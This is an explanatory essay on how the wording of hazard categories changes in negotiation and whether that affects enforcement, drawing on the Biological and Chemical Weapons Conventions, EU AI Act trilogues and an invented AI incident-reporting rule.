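# How the wording of hazard categories changes under negotiation, and whether it affects enforcement

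## What a hazard category does and how its wording can change

Rules about dangerous technologies usually attach a duty or a ban to a hazard category, which is a named class of uses, capabilities, substances or events. For example, a treaty bans a class of weapons, a statute requires companies to report a class of accidents, or an AI developer promises stronger safeguards for models above a certain level of ability.

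People negotiate the wording of these categories, sometimes for decades, and the final text can differ a good deal from the first draft. Diplomats negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Legislators negotiated the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, and SB 53, California's 2025 law on the largest AI developers. AI companies have rewritten their own safety policies and argued with defence officials over contract terms. The effect of deleting a word depends on what inspectors, regulators, courts or company officers do when something happens that the word would have covered, though critics of such changes tend to treat the deletion itself as a lost protection.

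An invented rule shows how a hazard category works: "An AI developer must report every serious malfunction to the Safety Office within 15 days. A serious malfunction is any event in which an AI system takes an action that its operator has forbidden." The category's name is "serious malfunction". Its trigger, the condition that puts an event inside the category, is the forbidden action. The consequence is the duty to report. The developer's own staff are the first to decide whether an event fits the definition. The Safety Office becomes involved later, if it has the power to inspect or fine. Enforcement means what the staff or the Safety Office do when an event appears to meet the trigger.

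### Four kinds of change

Suppose developers have ten such events a year. In three, the operator steps in before any damage occurs. Five cause losses between $10,000 and $1 million, and two cause larger losses. Under the first draft, all ten are reportable.

Drafters can change a category in four ways. *Renaming* alone leaves the trigger and consequence as they were. *Narrowing* adds a qualifier, an exception or a harm requirement, so that fewer events meet the trigger. A *threshold shift* changes the number or capability level at which the category begins. *Relocation* moves an item to another tier, annex or document, where a different consequence applies.

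| Draft | Edit | Kind of change | Reported in 15 days | Logged only | No duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First draft | | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | "Serious malfunction" becomes "critical incident" | Renaming | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Adds "causing a loss of at least $10,000" | Narrowing | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 4a | $10,000 becomes $1 million | Threshold shift | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 4b | Instead of 4a, losses from $10,000 to $1 million go to an annex that requires only an entry in the company's log | Relocation | 2 | 5 | 3 |

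The Safety Office receives the same two reports under drafts 4a and 4b. But under 4b, a visiting inspector can also open the log and learn of five more events.

Each change except renaming can also be made in the opposite direction. Lowering the threshold from $1 million to $10,000 raises the count from two to seven, and deleting the harm requirement brings it back to ten. The size of an edit doesn't reliably predict its effect. If every malfunction cost more than $2 million, raising the threshold from $10,000 to $1 million would not change the count.

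The effect of some qualifiers can't be counted. If draft 3 covered only losses that reach $10,000 "in the developer's reasonable judgement", the number would stay the same, but the Safety Office would have to show that the developer's estimate was unreasonable, which is harder than showing that it was wrong.

### The earlier-wording test

One can test whether an edit mattered by taking a real later event and checking whether the previous version would have treated it differently. Suppose draft 4a is in force and a malfunction costs $200,000. The developer does not have to report it but would have had to under draft 3, so the edit made a difference. A malfunction costing $3 million is reportable under both drafts. If the developer does not report it and the Safety Office does nothing, the change in wording did not cause that failure.

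One weakness of the test is that the earlier draft might never have become law. Where every participant holds a veto, the realistic alternative to weak wording may have been no agreement. Comparing the weak wording with the stronger draft then gives too much credit to a text that the participants could not have adopted.

Actors also adapt to the wording. If the threshold had been $10,000, a developer might have built better controls and avoided the $200,000 malfunction. It might equally have had an accountant value the loss at $9,500 to stay below the threshold. The test assumes behaviour stays the same, so it can understate the effect of stricter wording in the first case and overstate it in the second.

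Another problem is that people can only run the test on events they know about, and under draft 4a, eight of the ten events reach no public record unless someone leaks them.

### Where the changes become visible

Treaty negotiators often keep a rolling text, a draft that they reissue after each round with the disputed words in square brackets. Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, described this process at the Conference on Disarmament, the forum of 40 states in Geneva that was then drafting a chemical weapons ban. Wording that every delegation accepted appeared without brackets. Rival proposals, or a provision that even one delegation objected to, could go in brackets, and reservations went in footnotes. A new provision often began in an informal working document, moved to an appendix of material for further work, and later entered the rolling text.

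A reader who compares successive versions can see when a qualifier appeared and when negotiators removed its brackets, but the brackets do not show who objected. Titles also changed. "Permitted Activities" became "Activities Not Prohibited By The Convention", and a reader would have to check the text under the title to tell whether only the name changed.

The European Union's equivalent is the four-column document, a table used in negotiating laws. Under the Union's ordinary procedure, the European Commission proposes a law. The European Parliament, which represents citizens, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must then agree on an identical text (Del Monte 2025, *Understanding trilogue*). They usually do so in trilogues, which are closed negotiations among the three institutions. The table shows each institution's position and any compromise text they have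 provisionally agreed (ClientEarth, *Briefing on transparency in trilogues*). Each institution must still formally approve the informal deal (Council of the European Union, *Ordinary legislative procedure*).

A real table shows how much it can reveal. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) is a note that the Council's presidency sent to member states' representatives before the third trilogue on the AI Act. One row concerns the risks that a provider of a high-risk system must identify:

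- The Commission had written "known and foreseeable risks".
- Parliament wanted "reasonably foreseeable" risks, including those from misuse, and added democracy, the rule of law and the environment to the interests at stake.
- The Council preferred the risks "most likely to occur" in view of the system's intended purpose.
- The fourth column largely follows Parliament, with the list of protected interests in square brackets.

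Colours mark how settled each row is. Green means agreement at the technical level, yellow means agreement subject to Parliament's final checks, and red means the row must wait for a political decision. The presidency also used the note to ask governments where they would "indicate flexibility", which shows positions shifting.

Outsiders might not see the fourth column before the wording is settled. Emilio De Capitani, a former Parliament official, asked for such tables in 2015. Agence Europe's *Documents used in ongoing legislative negotiations between EU institutions* reported that Parliament identified seven, released five in full and blanked out the fourth column of the other two. De Capitani went to court, and the General Court of the European Union called trilogues a decisive stage of lawmaking, according to its press release on the judgment, *The European Parliament must in principle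 grant access, on specific request* (2018).

In California, legislative staff write an analysis of a bill for each committee that hears it. These analyses usually summarise the bill and recent amendments and list the organisations for and against, which makes it easier to connect a change with whoever wanted it. Companies sometimes attach a changelog to a policy, but they choose which changes to list and how to describe them, so comparing the full old and new versions is more reliable.

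"Negotiation" means different things in these settings. States at the Conference on Disarmament decide by consensus, so one government can keep a phrase that nearly everyone else would drop. Bernauer reports that most delegations wanted to strike the words "except for its final drafting" from the chemical weapons committee's mandate, but the words stayed, with the United States as the main opponent of the change. EU institutions decide by majority, so a single government can be outvoted. A company can revise its own policy without any other party's agreement. Its leadership decides under pressure from staff, critics, rivals and customers, and much of that pressure leaves no public record.

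### Why the choice of words might matter

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) places rules on three scales that are standard in international law scholarship. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the actors under it. Precision is how unambiguously it defines the conduct it requires, authorises or forbids. Delegation is how much authority third parties have to interpret and apply it. In a hazard category, precision depends mostly on the trigger and obligation mostly on the consequence, while delegation concerns the body that decides.

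The scales vary independently. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on substances that deplete the ozone layer, was binding and precise but gave third parties little authority. Competition law in the early European Economic Community was binding but vague. It worked because courts and officials had the authority to supply the missing detail.

That second case illustrates the difference between rules and standards. A rule such as "do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" settles in advance what counts as a violation. A standard such as "do not drive recklessly" leaves a court to decide afterwards. Where no court or agency has that authority, as in most of international relations, the actors a vague norm is meant to govern usually interpret it themselves.

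A more precise rule can be less strict. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally go 50 miles per hour and take "slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour less. A sign reading "drive slowly" would slow them down more than a limit of 55 would. Precise drafting can also create exceptions and loopholes. In the invented rule, "$1 million" is far more exact than "serious", but it excludes eight events out of ten.

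Negotiators are often vague on purpose, a practice diplomats call constructive ambiguity. Troitskiy, in *When is ‘Enough’ Enough?*, argues that a lack of clarity about an important part of a deal can help the parties close it. It can also leave them with quite different ideas of what they have signed. Soldatenko (2023), in *Constructive Ambiguity of the Budapest Memorandum at 28*, says that the 1994 memorandum on Ukraine was deliberately ambiguous so that its signatories could achieve significant goals, and that Russia later violated it. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, find that states, firms and activists often prefer softer arrangements, including less precise ones.

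The effect of soft wording on compliance is hard to measure because negotiators reserve it for duties they expect to be burdensome. If a state then neglects a softly worded duty, the cause could be the wording or the burden. In *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, Linos and Pegram (2016) looked for a case in which soft wording was not tied to burden, and chose the Paris Principles, a non-binding standard for national human rights institutions. A handful of practitioners drafted it over a couple of days in 1991, and governments adopted it in 1993 without weakening it.

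The two scholars checked 22 provisions against the charters of more than 100 institutions, according to their summary for the political science site Good Authority. Where the Principles used firm wording ("shall"), the probability that a country adopted the provision rose from 55 to 74 percent. Where the wording was weak ("may"), the probability stayed level or fell. To defend a bill that gave the national institution no power to hear complaints, Chile's minister pointed out that the Principles did not make that power indispensable.

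This is the best quantitative evidence here that a single word can change what governments do, but it covers only what they wrote into their laws, not whether they enforced them. The drafters may also have used "shall" for the powers that governments were more willing to grant, although this is less likely because they drafted in haste.

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states seldom break treaties deliberately. They attribute much apparent non-compliance to ambiguous language, a lack of capacity, or the time that social and economic change takes. Negotiators who cannot settle an issue cover it with "a formula that can mean what each party wants it to mean", leaving a zone of ambiguity in which nobody can say precisely what the treaty forbids.

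Their example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which required certain radars to stand "on the periphery of the national territory". The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border. It was debatable whether this counted as the periphery, and the United States did not react. Some observers thought this lack of reaction encouraged the Soviet Union to build the next one, at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres inland.

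Chayes and Chayes add that more detail does not always solve the problem, because it creates loopholes and encourages readers to infer that anything left off a list is allowed. As remedies, they prefer clarification, technical help and persuasion, with little role for punishment.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) object that states choose which treaties to make, and mostly choose ones they can easily keep. They compare this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces. To interpret compliance, one needs to know a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

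On this account, deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. In the paper's example, two states start with tariffs of 100 percent and are tempted to cheat on any agreed cut. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent.

If Chayes and Chayes are right, many failures of hazard categories should result from unclear triggers, and better drafting should help. Downs and colleagues' view implies that even a clear trigger will fail if it is demanding and nobody is willing to punish violations. It also implies that perfect compliance may only mean that the drafters chose a trigger that required little change from anyone.

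Even full compliance can achieve little. Chayes and Chayes themselves note that members of the whaling convention kept to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Depth is hard to measure because it requires guessing what would have happened without the rule. Downs and colleagues admit that their measure is crude, and suggest using either the situation when the parties signed or the earlier trend as a starting point.

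Compliance rates for the invented rule can mislead in the same way. Suppose developers report eight of the ten events under draft 1 and both of the reportable events under draft 4a. Compliance rises from 80 to 100 percent, but the Safety Office hears about six fewer malfunctions a year.

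## The Biological Weapons Convention: purposes instead of lists, and the failed protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans a whole class of weapons without naming any germ or poison. Whether an agent is banned depends on the purpose for which a state holds it. This rule, known as a general purpose criterion, applies whether or not the agent appears on any list. Tuzmukhamedov, in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling*, a legal introduction from 2021, notes that the treaty's 15 articles are together barely half as long as one article of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The biological treaty had 183 member states at the time, and it has never had inspectors.

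### From the British draft to Article I

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but not their possession, and many governments had reserved the right to retaliate in kind. In July 1968 Fred Mulley, the British minister responsible for disarmament, proposed dealing with biological weapons separately, because chemical weapons looked harder to restrict beyond the Protocol and international opinion on them was less clear. A British working paper of August 1968 called for a ban on using biological agents and on producing or possessing them for hostile purposes. Mulley presented a full draft in Geneva on 10 July 1969. CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019), part of a chronology of chemical and biological warfare policy, reprints the draft.

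The Soviet Union insisted on a joint ban on chemical and biological weapons until March 1971, when it and six allies submitted their own draft covering only biological weapons. On 5 August the Soviet group and the United States submitted identical texts, which appear in the Office of the Historian's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971). After less than eight weeks of amendments, twelve countries sponsored the version that became the treaty.

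| Point | British draft, July 1969 | US and Soviet drafts, August 1971 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use as a weapon | Banned "never in any circumstances" | No express ban | No express ban, but "never in any circumstances" now applies to developing and possessing |
| Agents covered | Biological agents that act "by infection or infestation" | Biological agents or toxins | Biological agents, or toxins "whatever their origin or method of production" |
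| Permitted purposes | Prophylactic (disease prevention) or other peaceful purposes | The same | Adds "protective" |
| Research | Banned if aimed at prohibited production | No ban on research, but a ban on "develop" | The same as August |
| Complaint that a state has used biological weapons | UN Secretary-General investigates | Goes to the Security Council | Goes to the Security Council |

The report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1971), the Geneva forum for these talks, identifies which countries wanted the late additions. The United Arab Republic (Egypt) asked for "never in any circumstances", a phrase from the British draft. Sweden proposed the broad wording on toxins. The Netherlands and Italy suggested adding the word "protective".

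Britain did not get its ban on use restored. In November 1971, Joseph Godber, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that this ban and the complaints procedure through the Secretary-General were the main differences between the British draft and the agreed one (Hansard, 1971). According to press headlines from August 1971, collected in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*, Britain refused to sponsor the US-Soviet text and sought changes. It then co-sponsored the September version.

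Losing the ban on use made little difference to what is illegal. A state can hardly use a weapon that it may not develop, produce or keep, and the Geneva Protocol still banned use for its own members. That left a gap for members of the Convention that had not joined the Protocol, of which there were 38 in 2021 by Tuzmukhamedov's count. The Convention's members closed the gap by interpretation, declaring at three of their five-yearly review conferences that any use inconsistent with peaceful purposes was effectively a violation of Article I.

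The loss of the earlier complaints procedure looks more serious, and a real event helps test whether the earlier wording would have made a difference. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin did not admit until 1992 that the military was responsible. Under the final text, the United States could have complained to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

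The British draft would not have helped, because it sent a complaint straight to the Secretary-General only when a member believed that another state had used biological weapons *against it*. Complaints about any other breach, including a secret weapons laboratory in another country, went to the Security Council first. The British idea of having the Secretary-General investigate allegations of use returned outside the treaty in the 1980s, when the UN General Assembly created a procedure for it.

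"Protective" is the only late addition that could count as narrowing the ban. The United States and the Soviet Union both stated that the word did not allow states to get round the ban and only made clear that they could develop ways to protect people against biological agents. But a state that tests masks, detectors or vaccines may want to hold some of the agents, and the treaty does not specify how much is enough for such tests.

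### Why the drafters used purposes

Doctors and vaccine makers study the same organisms that could serve as weapons. A treaty that listed banned organisms would have had to either include the anthrax bacterium, which would have banned work on anthrax vaccines, or leave it out, which would have permitted the weapon. The British draft dealt with this by banning agents "of types and in quantities that have no independent peaceful justification". Under this test, a vaccine laboratory can keep its cultures, but a state that produces far more than any vaccine programme could need is in breach. The word "independent" was gone by August 1971, but the test survived almost intact.

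A purpose test also covers agents nobody has thought of yet. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the chair of the current talks on the treaty pointed in August 2026 to reports that researchers had used artificial intelligence to design viruses not previously seen in nature. A state that made such a virus as a weapon would breach Article I as it has stood since 1972, even though no list written in 1971 could have included the virus.

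The drawback of defining weapons by purpose is that somebody has to judge the purpose. A customs officer can compare a label with a list, but an inspector deciding whether 50 litres of a culture have a peaceful justification needs to know what the laboratory does and what comparable laboratories hold. Early European competition law had courts and officials to make such judgements. Under the Convention, only the Security Council has that authority, and it has never decided a case under the treaty.

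In Geneva in 1971, Italy submitted a working paper on the problems of compiling a list of chemical, rather than biological, weapons to ban. The chemical weapons negotiators later combined a purpose test with three lists, called schedules.

### Are toxins chemical or biological?

Toxins are poisons that living organisms produce, though chemists can make some of them synthetically. They are biological in origin but cannot reproduce. A group of consultants to the World Health Organization wrote in 1970 that biological agents depend for their effects on multiplying inside the victim, and by that definition toxins are chemicals. The British draft of 1969 left toxins out because it covered only agents that cause harm by "infection or infestation".

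In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced the United States' use of biological weapons. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, the order behind the announcement, instructed officials to stop using the joint term "Chemical and Biological Warfare" and to refer instead to a chemical warfare programme and a biological research programme. Under the chemical programme, the country kept weapons for retaliation and gave up only their first use, while the biological programme was for defensive research. The order did not settle whether toxins were chemical weapons, which the armed forces could stockpile, or biological weapons, which they could not.

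One possible compromise was to give up toxins from living organisms but keep the option of synthetic ones. Gerard Smith, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued for renouncing both. He warned that keeping synthetic toxins would seriously complicate US ratification of the Geneva Protocol, and that visible American interest in toxins might encourage other countries to look into them. He also thought that giving them up would do little harm to the US position in later talks, because the United States could still insist on negotiating biological weapons separately and on verification for other chemical agents.

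Nixon took this view in February 1970. His order renounced the production, stockpiling and use of "chemical and biological toxins" for offensive purposes and confined military research on them to defence, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *United States Policy on Toxins*. It treated all toxins the same, wherever they came from, although the scientific question remained unsettled. The earlier-wording test gives a clear result here. If the November order had stood alone and officials had classed toxins as chemicals, the programme could have continued as a retaliatory stockpile. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, describes the February decision as ending the programme.

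Sweden's addition to Article I, "whatever their origin or method of production", served the same purpose in the treaty. The August 1971 drafts referred only to "toxins", so a government could have argued that a synthetic copy of a toxin was a chemical and fell under a chemical weapons treaty that did not yet exist. The added words ruled out that argument two decades before the Chemical Weapons Convention.

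Clear wording still had to be enforced. In 1975 a US Senate committee under Frank Church found that Central Intelligence Agency staff had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order. Nobody had checked the storeroom, although the category clearly covered the toxin.

### Lists and visits in the Ad Hoc Group

After the Cold War, the members tried to give the convention the inspectors it lacked. They set up an expert group on verification in 1991, and in 1994 they gave the Ad Hoc Group a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol. It met from 1995 to 2001. Under the plan, states would declare relevant laboratories and factories every year, and a new international organisation would visit some of them and investigate suspected violations.

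Lists of agents came back at this point, and the difficulty was deciding what they were for. A list that defined the banned weapons would have narrowed Article I, since governments could have treated anything missing from it as legal. The same list could instead trigger declarations, so that a laboratory working with a listed agent would have to report it, while the ban stayed as wide as before.

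By 1999 the delegations had not agreed on definitions, agent lists, equipment or thresholds. In the BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Proposals for further consideration by the Chairman and Friends of the Chair* (1999), the headings for all four are in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. The heading "Declarations" has no brackets, and the proposals under it run to about 45 pages, against two for agent lists, equipment and thresholds together. Another set of BWC Ad Hoc Group (1999) proposals put even the meaning of "biological and toxin weapons" in brackets. Russia pressed for definitions and quantity thresholds, which Western delegations resisted. Thresholds work poorly for biological weapons because organisms multiply, so a stock that is below the limit on the day of a visit can exceed it soon afterwards.

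Declaring defence programmes was another problem, because a state that declares its work on protection also tells potential enemies where it feels vulnerable. One BWC Ad Hoc Group text has brackets around a duty to declare the main objectives of producing or acquiring equipment for such programmes.

The routine inspections changed their name twice in eight months:

- In December 1998 the paper proposing text for them was the United Kingdom's *Random visits* (1998).
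- In January 1999 came Brazil, Chile, New Zealand and Norway's *Proposed language for the section on randomly-selected visits and Annex B* (1999).
- By July 1999 the section in the BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Outcome of discussions on measures to promote compliance* (1999) had the heading "Randomly-selected transparency visits".

The last of these names stayed in the composite text, the complete draft that the chair, Ambassador Tibor Tóth of Hungary, circulated in March 2001. Tóth had replaced the remaining brackets with his own compromises.

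"Random" and "randomly-selected" mean much the same, although the longer form makes it clearer that sites are chosen by chance and not on suspicion. "Transparency" is a bigger change because it describes the purpose of the visit. Supporters had argued in April 1999 that random visits would help to ensure that declarations were accurate and complete, and that being visited implied no accusation. A visit to check accuracy can end with a finding that a declaration is false, whereas a visit for transparency might only require the host to show the visitors around. The new label therefore fitted a weaker kind of visit, but the strength of the visits would have depended on the articles about access, and the composite text left the host state largely in control of what visitors could see.

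A later BWC Ad Hoc Group text kept visits separate from investigations, which had their own section and were meant for suspected breaches. The softer name therefore did not remove the stricter procedure. No visit of either kind ever took place, so there is no real case on which to test the change in wording.

### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001 Ambassador Donald Mahley, the chief US negotiator, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the composite text, even with changes. He argued that the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would do little to deter a country that wanted biological weapons. He also said its visits and declarations would put national security and confidential business information at risk. US officials also worried that other governments would use the protocol against export controls. They had some grounds for this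 worry, because one bracketed proposal would have committed members never to use the Convention to restrict transfers for peaceful purposes.

Supporters answered that nobody expected the protocol to detect every violation. They argued that declarations and visits would give governments more to compare with their own intelligence, and that a state with a secret programme would have to lie repeatedly and in detail. They said the host's control over access would help protect business secrets, and that chemical inspections had been under way since 1997 without driving companies out of business. Some added that the United States was complaining about weaknesses it had helped create by pushing for narrower declarations and weaker visits.

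The American objections were hard to satisfy together, because giving visitors more access would have made the protocol better at finding violations but worse at protecting secrets. The commercial objection looks weaker, given how much control the host had. The detection objection is more serious, since a government was unlikely to leave evidence of a weapon in a building it had declared.

Much of the Soviet programme ran inside Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation whose sites included large production plants and high-containment laboratories. The protocol's declaration triggers would have covered such facilities, so Moscow would have had to declare them falsely or hide them. A short visit under the host's control might well have found nothing. But other members could then have asked for clarification or an investigation on the basis of a specific false statement, which they could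 not do under the Convention alone. The protocol would probably have made the deception harder to keep up, but would not have exposed it reliably.

Mahley's phrase "even with changes" shows that the United States had rejected the protocol's approach rather than particular sentences. Because the Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, removing "transparency" or adding a longer list would not have saved the protocol. The negotiations stopped that summer.

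### Who enforces the ban now

The Convention still has no body that can inspect a laboratory or rule on whether a stock has a peaceful justification. Members exchange information under confidence-building measures, which are politically but not legally binding. A member that suspects a violation can raise it in consultations with other governments or take it to the Security Council.

Most day-to-day enforcement is national. Article IV requires each member to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory, and Tuzmukhamedov includes export controls and criminal penalties among the ways to do this. National controls use the kind of lists that the Convention omits. The Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries founded in 1985, maintains common lists of pathogens, toxins and equipment, and its members require licences to export the listed items. The United States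 has a list of "select agents" that laboratories may hold only if they register and meet security rules. Officials can apply these lists without proving anyone's intentions. A laboratory that breaks the rules commits a licensing offence, which may have nothing to do with weapons, and a state can obey every licensing rule and still violate Article I.

Importing countries have long objected that exporters alone decide what goes on such lists and who gets a licence. That dispute outlived the protocol and is one of the hardest issues in the Working Group on strengthening the Convention, which the members created at their 2022 review conference. The group's seven topics include compliance and verification, and Dando and Whitby (2024) quote the conference's president, Leonardo Bencini, as saying that no issue would be off the table, including legally binding measures. The members were careful not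 to reopen the earlier quarrel directly. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) includes a clause stating that the new group is without prejudice to the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, which formally still exists.

The Working Group had 60 working days over four years. After 50 of them, Richard Guthrie, who writes the daily reports for CBW Events (2026), nearly titled one "arguing over phrasing while biothreats develop". At the ninth session, in August 2026, for example, states disagreed over which verb to use for the Tianjin guidelines, a set of biosecurity guidelines that China supports, although none of the verbs proposed would oblige a laboratory to do anything. An earlier draft had "endorsed" the guidelines. The text now said "acknowledge", and China would not accept anything weaker. Iran suggested "take note", and the United States wanted to delete the sentence.

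The American questions about the words "legally-binding" in the verification section matter more because they affect whether any future inspection system could impose duties on states or would depend on their goodwill. By the end of the session, the delegations had formally or informally agreed on 93.5 percent of the draft, including most of the list of verification topics for future discussion, according to CBW Events. But the group works by consensus, so a single government can still block the whole report, in which case none of the agreed paragraphs would bind anyone.

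The tenth session, the last under the present mandate, opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a video message that the treaty had no permanent body to assess new science and no way to verify compliance. If the delegations agree, the draft report will go to the 2027 review conference with proposals for a scientific advisory mechanism and an international cooperation mechanism. The draft provides for a further working group to discuss verification.

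## How the Chemical Weapons Convention got its three schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, it has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Both treaties ban weapons by purpose, but inspectors cannot use purpose to choose which of the world's thousands of chemical plants to visit, because they visit a plant to find out its purpose. The negotiators therefore needed lists of chemicals, and they spent much of the 1980s arguing about how to sort the chemicals on them.

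### Toxicity classes

The early drafts sorted chemicals by how poisonous they are. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1989) contains the rolling text as it stood that February. Its classes depend on the median lethal dose, the amount per kilogram of body weight that kills half of a group of test animals:

- "Super-toxic lethal chemicals" have a median lethal dose of 0.5 milligrams or less when injected under the skin.
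- "Other lethal chemicals" have one between 0.5 and 10 milligrams.
- "Other harmful chemicals", a class still in square brackets, are the remaining toxic ones.

Alongside these stood "key precursors", ingredients that pose a significant risk because of their importance in making a toxic chemical.

A footnote warned that the figures might have to change slightly so that sulphur mustard, or mustard gas, one of the best-known chemical weapons, would count as super-toxic. Bernauer adds that published toxicity values often came from different test methods, so the delegations had to agree on standard procedures before the values could be compared.

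Toxicity was even less useful for classifying precursors, since an ingredient can be far less poisonous than the weapon made from it. The February text offered two versions of what a key precursor had to help produce: "[toxic chemicals prohibited by the Convention]" or a "[super-toxic lethal chemical]". The second would have left out ingredients for any weapon below the top toxicity class.

Six months later the classes were less settled. Bernauer reports that in the August 1989 version "other lethal chemicals" had gone back into brackets after earlier agreement, and a further class of "ultra-toxic chemicals" had been proposed. Delegations also disagreed about chemicals that normally incapacitate people without killing them. One bracketed phrase would have covered these only "at similar doses to those at which super-toxic lethal chemicals cause death".

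### From toxicity to risk

Sweden had proposed a different approach in 1985, with chemicals divided into three groups by the risk they posed to the treaty, meaning how far states had used them as weapons or might do so. Each group would have its own rules on declarations and verification. The committee took up the idea in 1986, and the groups became Schedules 1, 2 and 3. Bernauer explains that "risk" combined a chemical's toxicity with the purpose it could serve, and that negotiators also considered how a listing would affect peaceful industry.

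This made it possible to deal with a chemical such as phosgene, which armies used in the First World War and industry now makes in very large quantities. A class based on toxicity does not show how many factories inspectors would have to visit. Italy argued in a working paper that the link between a chemical's toxicity and its use as a weapon was weak, because a weapon also has to be cheap and easy enough to make in quantity.

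As the lists grew, the classes became less important. In 1989 the negotiators moved the toxicity values from Article II, which contains the definitions, to a new annex on chemicals. By June 1992 the classes were gone from the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992). The committee's German chairman, Adolf Ritter von Wagner, put that draft together from the agreed texts and his own compromises, and the definitions in the final treaty follow it closely.

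| Point | Rolling text, February 1989 | Treaty, 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classes | Three, the last in brackets | None |
| Incapacitating chemicals | "[including toxic chemicals which normally cause temporary incapacitation rather than death]" | Any chemical that can cause "death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm" |
| Precursors | Singles out key precursors, with their end product in dispute | Any reactant "at any stage in the production" of a toxic chemical |
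| Changing the schedules | By "[a majority vote]", "[consensus]" or tacit approval | The Executive Council's recommendation to adopt a change stands unless a member objects within 90 days; otherwise all members decide |
| Plants that must declare a Schedule 3 chemical | Those that "produced, processed, consumed or transferred more than [30] tonnes" | Those that produce more than 30 tonnes |

Dropping the classes did not narrow the ban. Together they had covered every toxic chemical, as long as the bracketed third class stayed in. The 1989 definition already exempted chemicals only if their purpose was permitted and their "types and quantities" fitted that purpose. China had complained that this definition did not express the general purpose criterion properly. The final Article II states the criterion more simply: "Toxic chemicals and their precursors, except where intended for purposes not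 prohibited".

The treaty also mentions binary weapons, which keep two chemicals apart until the weapon is on its way to the target. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted the treaty to name them because the United States was building them. The United States replied that the general definition already covered them, and Bernauer's analysis largely supports this. Naming them probably made no difference to what the treaty bans.

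### Who wanted what

In October 1987 the US Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members accounted for about 90 percent of the country's chemical production, endorsed the convention. It asked for protection of confidential business information and opposed any expansion of the planned verification measures. European and Japanese associations took similar positions.

The industry's clearest success was in opposing a proposed fourth schedule. This would have covered super-toxic chemicals that nobody had yet turned into weapons, on the theory that a plant equipped to handle them could quickly switch to nerve agents. In the February 1989 text, it applied to any plant making more than "[10] [100] [1,000]" kilograms a year of such a chemical, whether or not the chemical was listed by name. Drug companies, which work with such compounds in sensitive research laboratories, feared that their secrets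 would be exposed. Critics added that there might be thousands of these compounds, many of unknown toxicity.

Western governments, which had spent years demanding intrusive inspections that the Soviet bloc refused, now turned against the fourth schedule. The socialist states, which had accepted on-site inspection in 1987, defended it longest. The schedule lost its number in 1988, becoming "Schedule [...]", and in 1989 it was reduced to a part of Schedule 2. In the June 1992 draft, that part names only three toxic chemicals: amiton, PFIB and BZ.

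This narrowed the duty to declare. A drug company that makes 200 kilograms a year of an unscheduled super-toxic compound would have had to declare the plant under either the 10- or the 100-kilogram version of the 1989 text, but it does not have to under the 1993 treaty.

But the states that wanted wide inspections, some of them Western, got some of what they wanted. West Germany proposed short random checks at registered chemical plants. Britain wanted members to be able to request a fixed number of inspections at any site, civil or military, without accusing anyone of a breach. Opponents of the German plan said inspectors would waste time on thousands of irrelevant plants.

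The argument continued into the last months of the talks. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992) lists a paper on "other relevant facilities" that ten delegations, including the United States, Germany and Japan, submitted in May 1992. In June the chairman reported that plants making unlisted chemicals were one of the few issues still without a consensus.

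The final treaty put plants that make unlisted organic chemicals under separate rules, without a schedule. A site must be declared if it makes more than 200 tonnes of these chemicals a year, or if one of its plants makes more than 30 tonnes a year of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Inspectors may visit the larger sites. Negotiators had changed the trigger from toxicity to tonnage, which is easier to check and exempts most small research laboratories.

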